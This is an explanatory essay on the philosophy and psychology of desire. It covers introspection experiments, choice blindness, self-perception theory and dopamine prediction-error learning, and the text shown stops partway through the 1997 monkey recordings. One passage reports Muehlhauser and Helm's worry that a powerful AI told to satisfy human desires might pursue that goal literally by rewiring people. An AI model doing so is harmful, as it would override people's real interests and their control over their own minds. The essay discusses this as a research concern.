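# What People Really Want: Introspection, the Neuroscience of Reward, and the Inference of Values

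## What it is to want something, and three ways to find out

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so, such as wanting to drink a cup of tea or wanting one's children to do well. Most people think they know what they want. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt this, philosophers disagree about what kind of state a desire is, and neuroscientists have traced some of the circuits through which animals and people learn what to pursue. All of this work bears on the practical question of how anyone, including the person concerned, could find out what a person wants.

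Alice says she wants to make a living by writing, and she gets excited at the thought. But there is always something she has to do first, and she spends her evenings reading and commenting on a discussion site. Bob, who uses the same site, thinks being a writer would be cool but doesn't intend to do anything about it. So far they have written equally little. Most people would still say that Alice wants to be a writer more than Bob does, but are they right?

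### Desires, preferences and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from the typical effects of a desire. Someone who wants tea will usually make some, feel an urge to make it if she has to wait, enjoy the thought of it, keep thinking about it, and judge that tea would be a good idea. Alice shows nearly all of these signs with writing, but she doesn't sit down and write.

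Philosophers disagree over which of the signs, if any, is essential. The most widely held theory identifies a desire with a disposition to act. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) describes a similar account, which identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action rather than by any particular feeling. On such a view, Alice's glow is irrelevant. Her evenings don't settle the matter either, since a disposition can go unexercised for years if something else always takes priority.

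Much also depends on exactly what she wants. On most theories a desire is for a state of affairs, which everyday talk leaves vague. A person who wants tea may want to drink a cup soon, or only to have some eventually. "I want to be a writer" is vaguer still. Alice may want to spend her days writing, or she may want to have published a book. She could badly want to have published a book without wanting to spend her days writing, and then the glow and the idle evenings would both make sense.

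A desire is intrinsic when a person wants something for its own sake, and instrumental when she wants it as a means to something else. A person can want the same thing in both ways. A father, for example, wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. If Alice wants to write only for the income, learning that most writers earn very little should end the desire. If she wants to write for its own sake, the news makes the desire harder to satisfy but doesn't remove it. Philosophers add a less familiar case, the realizer desire. Perhaps Alice wants to make things for its own sake, and writing is a way of making things rather than a means to it. The difference matters to anyone acting for her, because if she wants something purely as a means, a better means can replace it at no loss to her.

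A desire can also persist without having any effect. Alice still wants to write when she is asleep. Philosophers call a desire in that state "standing", and "occurrent" when it is playing some part in her mind, whether or not she is conscious of it. The usual measure of strength is which of two desires a person would act on if she believed she could satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. Alice seems to face such a choice every evening, and she picks the discussion site every time. But other things are seldom equal at the end of a working day. A very sleepy parent is less ready to do things for a child, and nobody concludes that the parent now cares less about the child.

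The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, whereas a desire can concern one thing alone. So Alice can desire a writing life and still prefer the site to a blank page tonight. She can also have preferences that her choices will never express, such as preferring to win one lottery prize over another. And she may have desires about her own desires, which philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call second-order desires. An example would be a wish to be less drawn to the site.

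Alice's values are what matters to her in a way that could guide someone acting on her behalf. Many desires don't seem to qualify. If she feels an urge at one in the morning to answer one more comment, a friend looking after her interests would hardly treat that urge as an instruction.

Researchers who study learning use the word "value" for something different. In their models, a value is the learner's current numerical prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. A program that learns noughts and crosses, for example, can store an estimate of its chance of winning from every position. "Value estimate" is a safer name for such a number, because the program can have many of them without anything mattering to it. Economists and neuroscientists also speak of "subjective value", meaning how much an option is worth to a chooser at the time of the choice. Headlines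 saying that scientists have found value in the brain are usually about quantities of these kinds.

### What people say, what they do and what their brains do

What Alice says is the easiest evidence to get and often the most informative, since nobody who only watched her evenings would guess that she thinks about writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing how to learn people's preferences, points out two ways to take her answer. It may be an introspective report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, or it may be one more piece of behaviour, on a par with opening a laptop. The first reading depends on how good her access is, and experiments in which people fluently explained choices they had never made suggest that it can be poor. Alice may be describing a desire, or she may be giving the most plausible story about herself that she can find.

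Economists have a formal method for inferring preferences from choices, called revealed preference. In its simplest version, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she picks X from a set of options that also contains Y. An example from the same encyclopedia entry shows the problem. Erna is a dinner guest whose host offers her fruit. If the basket holds a single apple, she politely takes nothing, but if it holds an apple and an orange, she takes the apple. In the first case she could have had the apple, so taking nothing ranks at least as high as taking the apple. In the second she could have taken nothing, so taking the apple ranks at least as high as taking nothing. The method therefore implies that she is indifferent between an apple and no apple, when her choices differ only because taking the last apple would be rude.

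Søraker and Brey (2007), in *Ambient Intelligence and Problems with Inferring Desires from Behaviour*, give a more general reason for caution. They discuss household technology that infers its users' wishes from their ordinary movements, such as an imagined bedroom that treats restless rolling in the morning as a sign that the sleeper will soon want coffee. But a person who reaches for a cup of coffee may want the coffee or the cup, may fear that a nearby child will spill it, or may want tea and believe that the cup contains tea. Someone who does want coffee may leave the cup alone because she thinks it is too hot. A whole web of desires, beliefs and fears explains an act, and many different webs would produce the same one. Søraker and Brey add that people who live with such devices will start to move in ways that the devices can interpret, so their behaviour changes once somebody begins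 to use it as evidence.

Alice's evenings fit a lack of interest in writing, but they fit equally well a strong desire to write combined with a dread of finding out that she is no good, or with a belief that writing comments is useful practice. Bob's evenings look the same from outside. If both had a free month and a quiet room, and Alice wrote while Bob did not, that would be evidence that she wants to write. If she still didn't write, dread would remain a possible explanation.

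Suppose a scanner shows strong activity in one of Alice's reward-related brain regions when she imagines a finished book. Researchers learn to interpret such signals largely by matching them with what many people choose or report, so mistakes in those choices and reports can carry over into how they read Alice's scan. Her signal might also reflect the applause she imagines and have little to do with writing.

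### Muehlhauser's argument for looking at the brain

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, later of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that what people say and do is not good enough evidence of what they want. His reasoning was roughly as follows.

1. Introspection often misreports motives. People do not know what many of their desires are, or where those desires came from.
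2. So a world rebuilt to match people's own descriptions of what they want would probably fail to give them what they want.
3. Inferring desires from behaviour alone probably won't work either.
4. A less naive account of what people want should therefore study motivation in the brain, at the level of its algorithms.

An algorithm, in this sense, is the procedure a brain uses to make a choice, as distinct from the anatomy that carries out the procedure. Two people may walk into the same café, one because she has thought about where the coffee is best and the other because she always turns left there. A description of their algorithms would distinguish them, even though a record of their choices would not.

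Muehlhauser had some reason to think such a description was within reach. *The Neuroscience of Desire*, his essay from earlier that year, reports that more than a dozen studies had found that particular parts of the brain represent the subjective value of quite different goods on a common scale. The essay also describes a dispute that mattered to his project, over whether the brain's separate valuation systems assign conflicting values to the same action or all contribute to a single valuation. He leaned towards the second view but thought the evidence was too evenly balanced to decide.

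Some steps of the 2011 argument are better supported than others. Nearly all of Muehlhauser's evidence concerns introspection. For the claim about behaviour he cited only Søraker and Brey, who criticise inference from behaviour alone. Their coffee cup example does not show how well an observer might do by combining behaviour with speech and some knowledge of the person's circumstances. The last step also assumes that studying the brain would do better, and that whatever it found would deserve to be called what the person wants, which early readers disputed.

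Ordinary life rarely calls for such an exact account. A friend choosing a present for Alice can use common sense to fill the gaps in what she says. But Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, are concerned with machines. They consider the proposal that people should build advanced AI to want what humans want, and argue that a sufficiently powerful machine would pursue its stated goal literally and by the most efficient route. A machine told to satisfy human desires might find it easier to rewire people so that lying quietly on the ground satisfied them completely than to build the world they now hope for. Conflicting desires would make rewiring even more attractive, because no possible world could satisfy them all.

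Muehlhauser and Helm wanted a machine to serve the values that people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have, rather than whatever desires a brain scan might reveal. Findings about the brain would be the raw material for working out those values. One of the unsolved problems the chapter lists is how to get a coherent set of values from the brain's complex valuation processes.

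### The brain regions and the methods

Much of the research on wanting concerns a few brain regions. Dopamine neurons sit in neighbouring clusters in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. They are few, but their fibres reach widely, and the dopamine they release affects learning and the effort an animal puts into getting things. Many of the fibres end in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. Its lower front part includes the nucleus accumbens, which researchers often study in experiments on reward.

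The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eye sockets and overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is in the lower middle of the frontal lobes. Activity in these regions tends to rise the more an option is worth to the person considering it. *The Neuroscience of Desire* places the common scale in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors the state of the body and helps to produce hunger and thirst. The amygdala, deep in each temporal lobe, is important for learning which cues predict a threat or a reward. In a primer for the Society for Neuroscience, Deborah Halber notes that stimulating some areas of the amygdala can trigger rage, while removing specific sections makes laboratory animals more docile.

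Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen that lag behind nerve activity by a few seconds. It works in healthy people, but each point in the image typically pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Single-cell recording uses a thin electrode to detect each electrical impulse from a single neuron. Because the electrode has to be inserted into the brain, this is usually done in animals, or occasionally in patients who need brain surgery anyway.

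Both of these methods observe the brain without changing it, and correlation alone cannot show that brain activity causes behavior. Optogenetics can test for causes because it lets experimenters control the activity. They give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch those neurons on or off within milliseconds. If a rat works harder for a reward whenever the light activates certain cells, and experimenters have ruled out other explanations such as general restlessness, then activity in those cells is part of the cause.

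The most precise tools for studying wanting are seldom used on people, and much of the best evidence about its causes comes from rats and mice, which cannot say what they want. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) observe that animal studies cannot reveal how the brain relates to the subjective states that accompany motivation, which is one reason researchers increasingly add human imaging to them. For Alice, who can say what she wants, the realistic option is a brain scanner.

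## How well people know their own desires

Alice could be wrong about her own desires in at least three ways. She may not want to write at all, even though she has told people for years that she does. She may want something related, such as to have published a book, and mistake it for wanting to spend her days writing. Or she may be right that she wants to write but wrong about why she picked it over pottery.

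Muehlhauser's argument for studying the brain doesn't distinguish between the kinds of mistakes people make about their own minds. Most of the famous experiments concern mistakes about reasons, which tell us only a little about the other kinds. For example, a man who can't say why he fell in love with his wife may still know that he loves her.

Introspection is, roughly, a way of learning about one's own current state of mind without the sort of evidence an outsider would use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few people would call it introspection if someone discovered she was angry by seeing her face in a mirror. So we can ask whether Alice's reports are accurate, and also whether she arrives at them by looking inward or by guessing about herself as a friend might.

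### Explaining a choice

In the 1970s two psychologists showed 52 passing shoppers four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason for their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it. A survey of 378 people using four different nightgowns also found a preference for items on the right.

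*Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes many experiments in which people misidentified what had influenced them. In one, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, cues of this kind doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students talked about the box or their mothers. In another experiment, students watched a teacher with a foreign accent behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance irritating and said that these had made them dislike him, but in fact his coldness had made them dislike his accent.

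Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked for a reason, they work out what would plausibly cause a choice like that, using theories that come mostly from their culture, rather than remembering how they decided. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. On this account, his explanation will often be true, but someone else from his culture should be able to guess it about as well.

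Nisbett tested that prediction with Nancy Bellows. Women read a file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor, in which the experimenters varied five details, such as her attractiveness and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and reported how much each detail had swayed them. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would sway a person. For intelligence, the readers' reports closely matched the true effects, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), and the outsiders' guesses scored 0.98. For the other judgements, the readers' reports were poor guides to the true effects, at −0.31 for likeability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the outsiders did about equally badly.

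These experiments by Nisbett and Wilson are strong evidence that people can fluently explain their behavior without knowing what caused it, but the experiments have limitations. The researchers deliberately looked for influences that people would miss, and they often predicted wrongly which factors would matter. Most of those they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant did affect people. They also conceded that shoppers might have denied being influenced by an item's position to avoid looking silly, and that a person who named some other cause may have named the more important one.

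People who deny that something influenced them may also be right, if it affected only some of the group. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *The limits of introspection*, an essay by the blogger Yvain that popularised these studies. In one experiment, people who had taken a dummy pill put up with much stronger electric shocks, and only three of the twelve connected this with the pill, but perhaps it had affected only those three. Similarly, in the detergent experiment, if cues raise the share of people giving an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway, and they are right to give the box as their reason. This problem doesn't invalidate the result, because for some of the eight target words nobody reported any influence from the cues, and for others far more people reported one than the cues could have affected. The problem hardly arises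 with the stockings, because the pairs were identical and no difference in the knit can explain the choice.

Other psychologists soon criticised the work. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants' guesses about what the experimenter expected could explain the data. Critics also reanalysed the job applicant study and found clear signs that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Direct replications of the original experiments are harder to find. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no research programme was continuing the work, although Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent study of consciousness.

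A philosophical objection seems to me more important than the statistical ones for judging Alice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tested the wrong thing. The shoppers failed to identify a cause of their decision, which is different from failing to observe the decision itself. They also had to answer afterwards, by remembering and reasoning. A shopper could be fully aware of leaning towards the last pair without knowing that its position caused this.

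### A better test of introspection

Nobody would list an item's position on a table as a reason for choosing it. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well people know the influence of considerations they actually weigh. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's actual choices.

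The match was close. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It fell to 0.57 when people chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer for one of their picks. Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People were less accurate at describing how they had decided. They had to say whether they had used each of three shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, or considering only which home was better on an attribute and not by how much. Between 35% and 47% were right about all three, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

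Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the true influences are plausible ones, so accuracy alone wouldn't refute them. Morris and his colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. That made the observers harder to beat than the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study, who had only a general description. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, even without a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They evidently knew something about how they chose that the observers didn't learn from seeing the choices.

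The participants' knowledge of their desires might not have come from introspection. A person could already have a theory about herself ("I'd hate a small home") and report that. Morris and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. If people were drawing on memories of past choices, those with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, and they weren't. The researchers accept that they can't rule it out.

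The result surprised specialists. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average guess was 0.44, while senior faculty guessed 0.32. Decision scientists have taught for decades that people don't know why they choose what they do, and they apparently believed this more strongly than the evidence warranted.

Still, choosing between homes described in a table is about as easy a test of self-knowledge as one could design. The attributes are labeled, the choices repeat, and the experimenters had told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing. Real career decisions don't come laid out in a table. Individual accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Differences in how people chose, how well the models fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation.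 Neither the personal traits that the researchers measured nor people's own ratings of their insight into themselves predicted who would be accurate. Alice may be one of the accurate people, but her confidence that she is one isn't evidence for it.

### Mistaking what one wants

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people notice when they are given the option they rejected, as they should if they know what they want. An experimenter showed each participant pairs of photographs of women's faces. The participant pointed to the more attractive face in each pair, then was handed the photograph to explain the choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other face instead. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, a failure the researchers call choice blindness.

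Most participants then explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. One said "I liked the earrings" when the face originally chosen had none (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011, *Preference Change through Choice*). These explanations were no less detailed, emotional or confident than explanations of real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch and kept quiet out of politeness.

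The face experiment is better evidence about people's reasons than the stocking experiment, because earrings on a rejected face can't have been why someone chose the other one. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because two strangers' faces, seen for a few seconds, don't matter much to anybody. A person may have had a slight preference, acted on it and forgotten it, which would be a failure of memory rather than a mistake about a desire.

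The effect extends beyond faces. The same researchers ran a tasting stall in a supermarket and used jars with a hidden second chamber to switch jams and teas. Customers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and fewer than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Johansson and Hall's group also report the effect for moral judgements on contested political issues, and other researchers have found it for choices made by touch.

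A follow-up shows that the swap can also change people's later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) gave 40 people 15 pairs of faces and swapped three of each person's choices, 120 in all. Participants spotted 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% when they rated the faces. For a further 13%, they said at the end that something had seemed odd. After the first round, everyone chose again from the same pairs, with no swaps. People picked the same face 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. After swaps they hadn't noticed, the figure was 43.8%, so they were more likely to choose the face they had first rejected.

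That last comparison may mislead, because people who cared least about a pair may have been both the least likely to notice a swap and the most likely to switch. The comparison between 93.3% and 56.6% avoids this problem because it counts every swap and the experimenters assigned the swaps at random. The original preferences partly survived. When participants rated all the faces singly at the end, they rated the ones they had first chosen 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale than the ones they had rejected if the faces had been swapped, and 1.2 points higher if they hadn't. People seem to have begun with real but mild preferences, which a false belief about their own choice could largely cancel.

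People can also know which of two outcomes they want more without having a stable idea of what it is worth to them. In experiments that Johansson, Hall and Chater review, people could pay to avoid pain. They reliably paid more to avoid the worse of two pains, but the amount they would pay to avoid a particular pain varied widely with the other pain on offer and how much cash they had.

A person can also know what she wants and be wrong about whether she will enjoy it. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The young academics expected the decision to make a large difference, but those who had already been through it were about equally happy whether or not they had got tenure. Many later studies found that people overestimate how strongly or how long an event will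 affect them. In 2012 a group led by Linda Levine argued that this is partly because researchers ask people to predict how they will feel about an event, but later ask them how they feel in general. Predictions were considerably more accurate when both questions concerned the event. Gilbert and Wilson disputed this argument, and the size of the error remains uncertain.

Whether misprediction counts as ignorance of one's desires depends on the desire. Katja Grace (2016), in *How do we know our own desires?*, observes that we allow people to be wrong about which of two cookies they want, because they may not know which is delicious, but trust them when they say that they want something delicious. If Alice wants a book with her name on it only because she expects it to make her happy, and it won't, then she has picked the wrong cookie. But if she wants it for its own sake she has made no mistake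 about the desire, even if publication leaves her flat. (Some philosophers hold that a desire simply is a disposition to take pleasure in something, and they would describe her case differently.)

### Inferring a want from behaviour

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory offers one explanation of why believing that you chose a face makes you like it. If a colleague takes the stairs every day even though the lift is working and nobody is making him, we conclude that he likes the exercise. According to Bem, we often learn about our own desires in the same way. When the inner signs of a preference are faint or ambiguous, a person looks at what she has done and, if nothing outside her could have produced it, concludes that she must have wanted to do it. Someone who believes she picked a face, and that nobody made her, therefore infers that she prefers it.

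Cognitive dissonance theory, the older rival, holds that people revise their opinions to relieve discomfort. A person who has given up an attractive option, or done something that conflicts with her opinions, finds the conflict unpleasant. She can't undo the act, so she changes the opinion. In a 1965 experiment that Yvain describes, people ate an insect at the request of either a pleasant researcher or a rude one. Only those who had obeyed the rude one claimed to have liked it. According to dissonance theory, they needed to justify having given in to somebody disagreeable. Self-perception theory doesn't require any distress. They could see that they hadn't eaten the insect to please a nice man, so they concluded that they must not have minded it.

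Because the two theories so often make the same predictions, experiments rarely distinguish between them, and for years much of the evidence for both had a flaw. In the standard procedure, people rate some objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises. But ratings are imprecise, and the choice is further evidence of which object the person already preferred, so the second rating may move towards the choice even if no preference has changed. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen demonstrated this in 2010 by having people choose only after the second rating. The ratings of the two objects still spread apart. The face-swapping study avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which face a person believes she chose, so any drift towards her original preference would work against the effect.

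Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, avoided it in another way. They told 20 people that two faces would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to use intuition to choose the one they preferred. Both flashes showed the same irrelevant face. The computer then displayed two new faces and marked one as the participant's choice, and ratings of the marked faces rose. Ratings didn't change when a second group of 20 chose the face they did *not* prefer, or when participants chose the "rounder" face. In a last experiment, participants learned that their choices had been random and still came to like the chosen faces more.

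Nakamura and Kawabata count the second result against dissonance theory, which predicts that liking for rejected faces should change too. It seems to me to count about as much against self-perception theory, since people who see themselves reject a face should infer that they dislike it. The last result is a bigger problem for self-perception theory, because a choice you know to be random is no evidence of what you like. With 20 people in a group, though, the study could have missed a small effect. A reasonable reading is that believing you chose something makes you like it a little more, and that neither theory fully explains how.

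The best-known evidence for self-perception theory is a nursery school study by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) of children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the children could use the pens again during free play. Those who had drawn for a promised certificate now spent about half as much time drawing as the other two groups. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. On Bem's account, a child who has drawn for a prize attributes her drawing to the prize, and so infers that she doesn't like drawing much. Dissonance theory does little to explain the result, because there is nothing uncomfortable about getting a prize for something you enjoy.

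The finding has held up, within limits. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that expected tangible rewards tend to reduce people's later interest in an activity, while praise tends to increase it. Other reviewers thought rewards did harm in fewer cases, and the debate was long.

In the nursery experiment, Lepper and his colleagues measured how long children drew, which does not prove that the children misjudged what they wanted. A child who draws less may simply want to draw less. If the certificate turned drawing into a chore, it changed the child's desire, and she could know what she now wanted. To show a mistake, an experimenter would have to find children who still wanted to draw as much as before but sincerely denied it.

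### Looking at the thing instead of oneself

Self-perception theory applies when the inner signs are weak. But people often seem to know what they want without reviewing their behaviour, and philosophers have tried to explain how. One idea starts with how people know their own beliefs. Gareth Evans remarked that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider whether war is likely rather than search your mind for the belief. Philosophers call such self-knowledge transparent, because you look through the mental state to what it is about.

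Alex Byrne extends this to desire. To find out whether I want to go to the sushi bar, I consider whether going would be desirable, in the ordinary sense of pleasant or excellent, and if it would, I conclude that I want to. On this account, I need no special inner sense to detect my desires, only the ability to think about the things I might want. Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends a version in which the judgement covers everything the person takes to be relevant. In Roche's example, he likes music and knows a good teacher, but he lacks time and has a bad back, so he judges that learning the tuba would be undesirable and correctly concludes that he doesn't want to.

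The method is reliable only if people mostly want what they judge desirable. Byrne himself describes lying miserably on a sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would do him good, and not wanting to go. He replies that in such a case he wouldn't use the method, because he already knows he intends to stay there.

Ashwell (2010), in *Knowing Our Desires*, thinks Byrne's account has a deeper problem, because what she judges valuable and what she wants can differ. She knows that exercise is valuable and that she doesn't want to do it. She can also know that she wants another drink while judging it a bad idea. Byrne can try to explain the drink by taking "valuable" to mean only that there is something to be said for it. But that makes cases like exercise harder to explain. There is something to be said for burning the family photographs on a cold night, since they would keep her warm, but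 she has no desire to burn them.

Ashwell looks for a better version. People can come to believe that a thing is valuable because a dentist or a newspaper recommends it, even if it doesn't appeal to them at all. Desire seems to go with whether the thing *looks* good to the person, as a cake looks tasty. For example, a second drink can look good to someone who has decided against it, and exercise may not look good to them even if their doctor recommends it.

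Ashwell then argues that attending to the object is not enough to know whether we want it. Research on reward suggests that liking and motivation can occur separately, so a thing might look delightful to someone who feels no pull towards it, and that person would presumably know they felt none. Ashwell also notes that children talk about people wanting different things at around two and a half, before they understand that people can believe different things. If desires appeared simply as good qualities in objects, children should instead assume that everyone wants what they want. She concludes that we have to attend both to the object and to whether we feel drawn to it.

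Roche accepts that in such cases people may need other methods to learn what they want. He imagines Sinclair, who has resolved to quit smoking but keeps checking his watch before his break and picturing a cigarette. Sinclair may have an urge but no real desire. Or he may want a cigarette and infer this from the watch-checking and the mental pictures, as an observer would. Roche may be right that most desires cause no such trouble, because people generally want things they also think desirable, such as healthy children and a competent mechanic. But a method that has to be supplemented whenever judgement and motivation diverge is of little use to Alice. She judges that a writing life would be good, but she needs to know whether she is drawn to it or has absorbed the idea that it is admirable, as Ashwell absorbed her dentist's views on flossing.

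Grace reports that she sometimes feels a longing without knowing what it is for. To find out, she imagines a glass of water, then company, and notices whether either appeals. She wonders whether she also identifies the desires she seems to know at once by guessing and testing, only faster.

### Invented reasons that come true

Cushman (2019) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that explaining our actions after the fact is useful, even when the explanation is false. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms rather than from weighing consequences. Afterwards they make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then often adopt them. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. The reasoning never took place, but habits and norms often contain information that people can use only after turning it into explicit beliefs and desires.

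The woman in the café example always turns left at the corner and, when asked why, says she likes the coffee there. That explanation is false for this morning, when she turned left out of habit. But she probably acquired the habit because the coffee was good, so the desire she invented reflects something true about her. It is also useful to her. If the café moves, she would walk to the empty shop out of habit, but wanting that coffee can lead her to go to the new address instead.

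The argument works only if the hidden influence was worth something. A habit shaped by years of good coffee is worth translating into a desire. But a shopper drawn to a pair of stockings because it was on the right learns nothing by deciding that she must care about fine knitting. The two invented desires may feel the same to the people who have them. A made-up desire can also become real once a person adopts it. Many of the people who explained why they liked a face they had rejected later chose that face, so their explanations were a fair guide to their later choices even though they were wrong about the earlier ones.

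### What Alice could be wrong about

Muehlhauser's best-supported claim about introspection, judging by the experiments, is that people can be wrong about where their desires come from. People miss influences on their choices and cite plausible ones instead, at least when the real influence is odd or hidden, but they describe the considerations they deliberately weigh much better than psychologists had expected. There is decent evidence that people can be unsure or mistaken about exactly what they want, mostly when the preference was mild. The evidence that they are often wrong about whether they want something at all is much weaker. Even Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does, though they thought that people in some dissonance experiments had failed to notice their own motivational responses.

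Part of the reason may be that such errors are hard to catch. An experimenter who arranges the stockings knows what influenced the shoppers. No one has comparable knowledge about Alice. Showing that she doesn't want to write would require an independent measure of wanting, and the candidates are behaviour and brain signals, whose meaning is disputed. Experiments on "wanting" without awareness come closest, but they concern the pull of cues more than ambitions like hers.

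So a friend has fair grounds to believe Alice when she says she wants something to do with writing. He should be less sure that she wants the daily work, and could ask her to picture an ordinary Tuesday at the desk as well as the finished book. He should be least sure of her explanation for not having started, which is that there is always something she has to do first. She probably thinks this is too obvious to question, but in the experiments people readily gave plausible explanations of their own behaviour whether or not they were true.

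## How the brain learns what to pursue

Dopamine is the obvious place to look for a measure of wanting that doesn't depend on what Alice says or how she spends her evenings. Its role in learning has a precise mathematical theory, the sort of description of motivation that Muehlhauser was hoping for. Most neuroscientists have worked with some version of the theory since the 1990s, although a rival has seriously challenged it since 2022.

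### Learning from surprise

The theory comes from computer science and uses four ideas. A learner is always in some situation, such as standing at a junction in a maze. It takes an action, such as turning left. A reward sometimes follows, and here "reward" means any event that the learner treats as a signal to repeat what led to it. The learner also stores a value for each situation, which is its estimate of all the reward still to come from there.

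Value estimates help an animal work out which of its actions was a mistake. If a rat learns from rewards alone, it may not discover a wrong turn until it reaches a dead end many steps later, and by then it can't tell which turn was the mistake. If it also has a rough value estimate for every junction, it can detect the mistake immediately, because the turn has taken it from a promising place to a poor one.

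Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a way to learn such estimates in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn. At each step, the learner calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the value estimate for the situation the learner is leaving, V(next) is the estimate for the one it has just entered, and r is the reward it got on the way. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, each extra step of delay takes a tenth off what a reward is worth. The true value of a situation is the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the next reward and r₂ the one after that. So if the estimates were correct, V(now) would on average equal r + γV(next). The prediction error δ (delta) is the difference between the two, positive when things turn out better than the learner predicted and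 negative when they turn out worse.

The learner then corrects its estimate:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The arrow means "becomes", and α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error is used in the correction.

Suppose a monkey is waiting, and at unpredictable moments a light comes on, followed by a drop of juice. The juice is worth 1, α is 0.5, and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. All the estimates start at zero, and for simplicity the estimate for waiting stays there. The error when the light comes on is then V(light), and the error when the juice arrives is 1 − V(light).

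| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | New estimate for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 5 (no juice) | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.47 |

On the first trial, the light means nothing and the juice is a complete surprise. By the fourth, nearly all of the surprise comes from the light. On the fifth, the experimenter withholds the juice, and the prediction error is negative and almost as large as on the first trial.

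Psychologists already suspected that animals learn from surprise. In the 1960s Leon Kamin discovered an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a sound that is later added to the light, even though food follows the sound every time. Because the light already predicts the food, δ is close to zero, so the equations also predict almost no learning about the sound.

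### The recordings of 1997

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this algorithm with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light appeared. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired their burst when the light appeared instead of after the juice.

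When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due. The drop came more than a second after the light, and nothing happened at that moment to trigger it, so the monkey's brain must have been keeping track of the time. Juice that came half a second early or late also produced a burst. The three main results match the first, fourth and fifth trials in the table.

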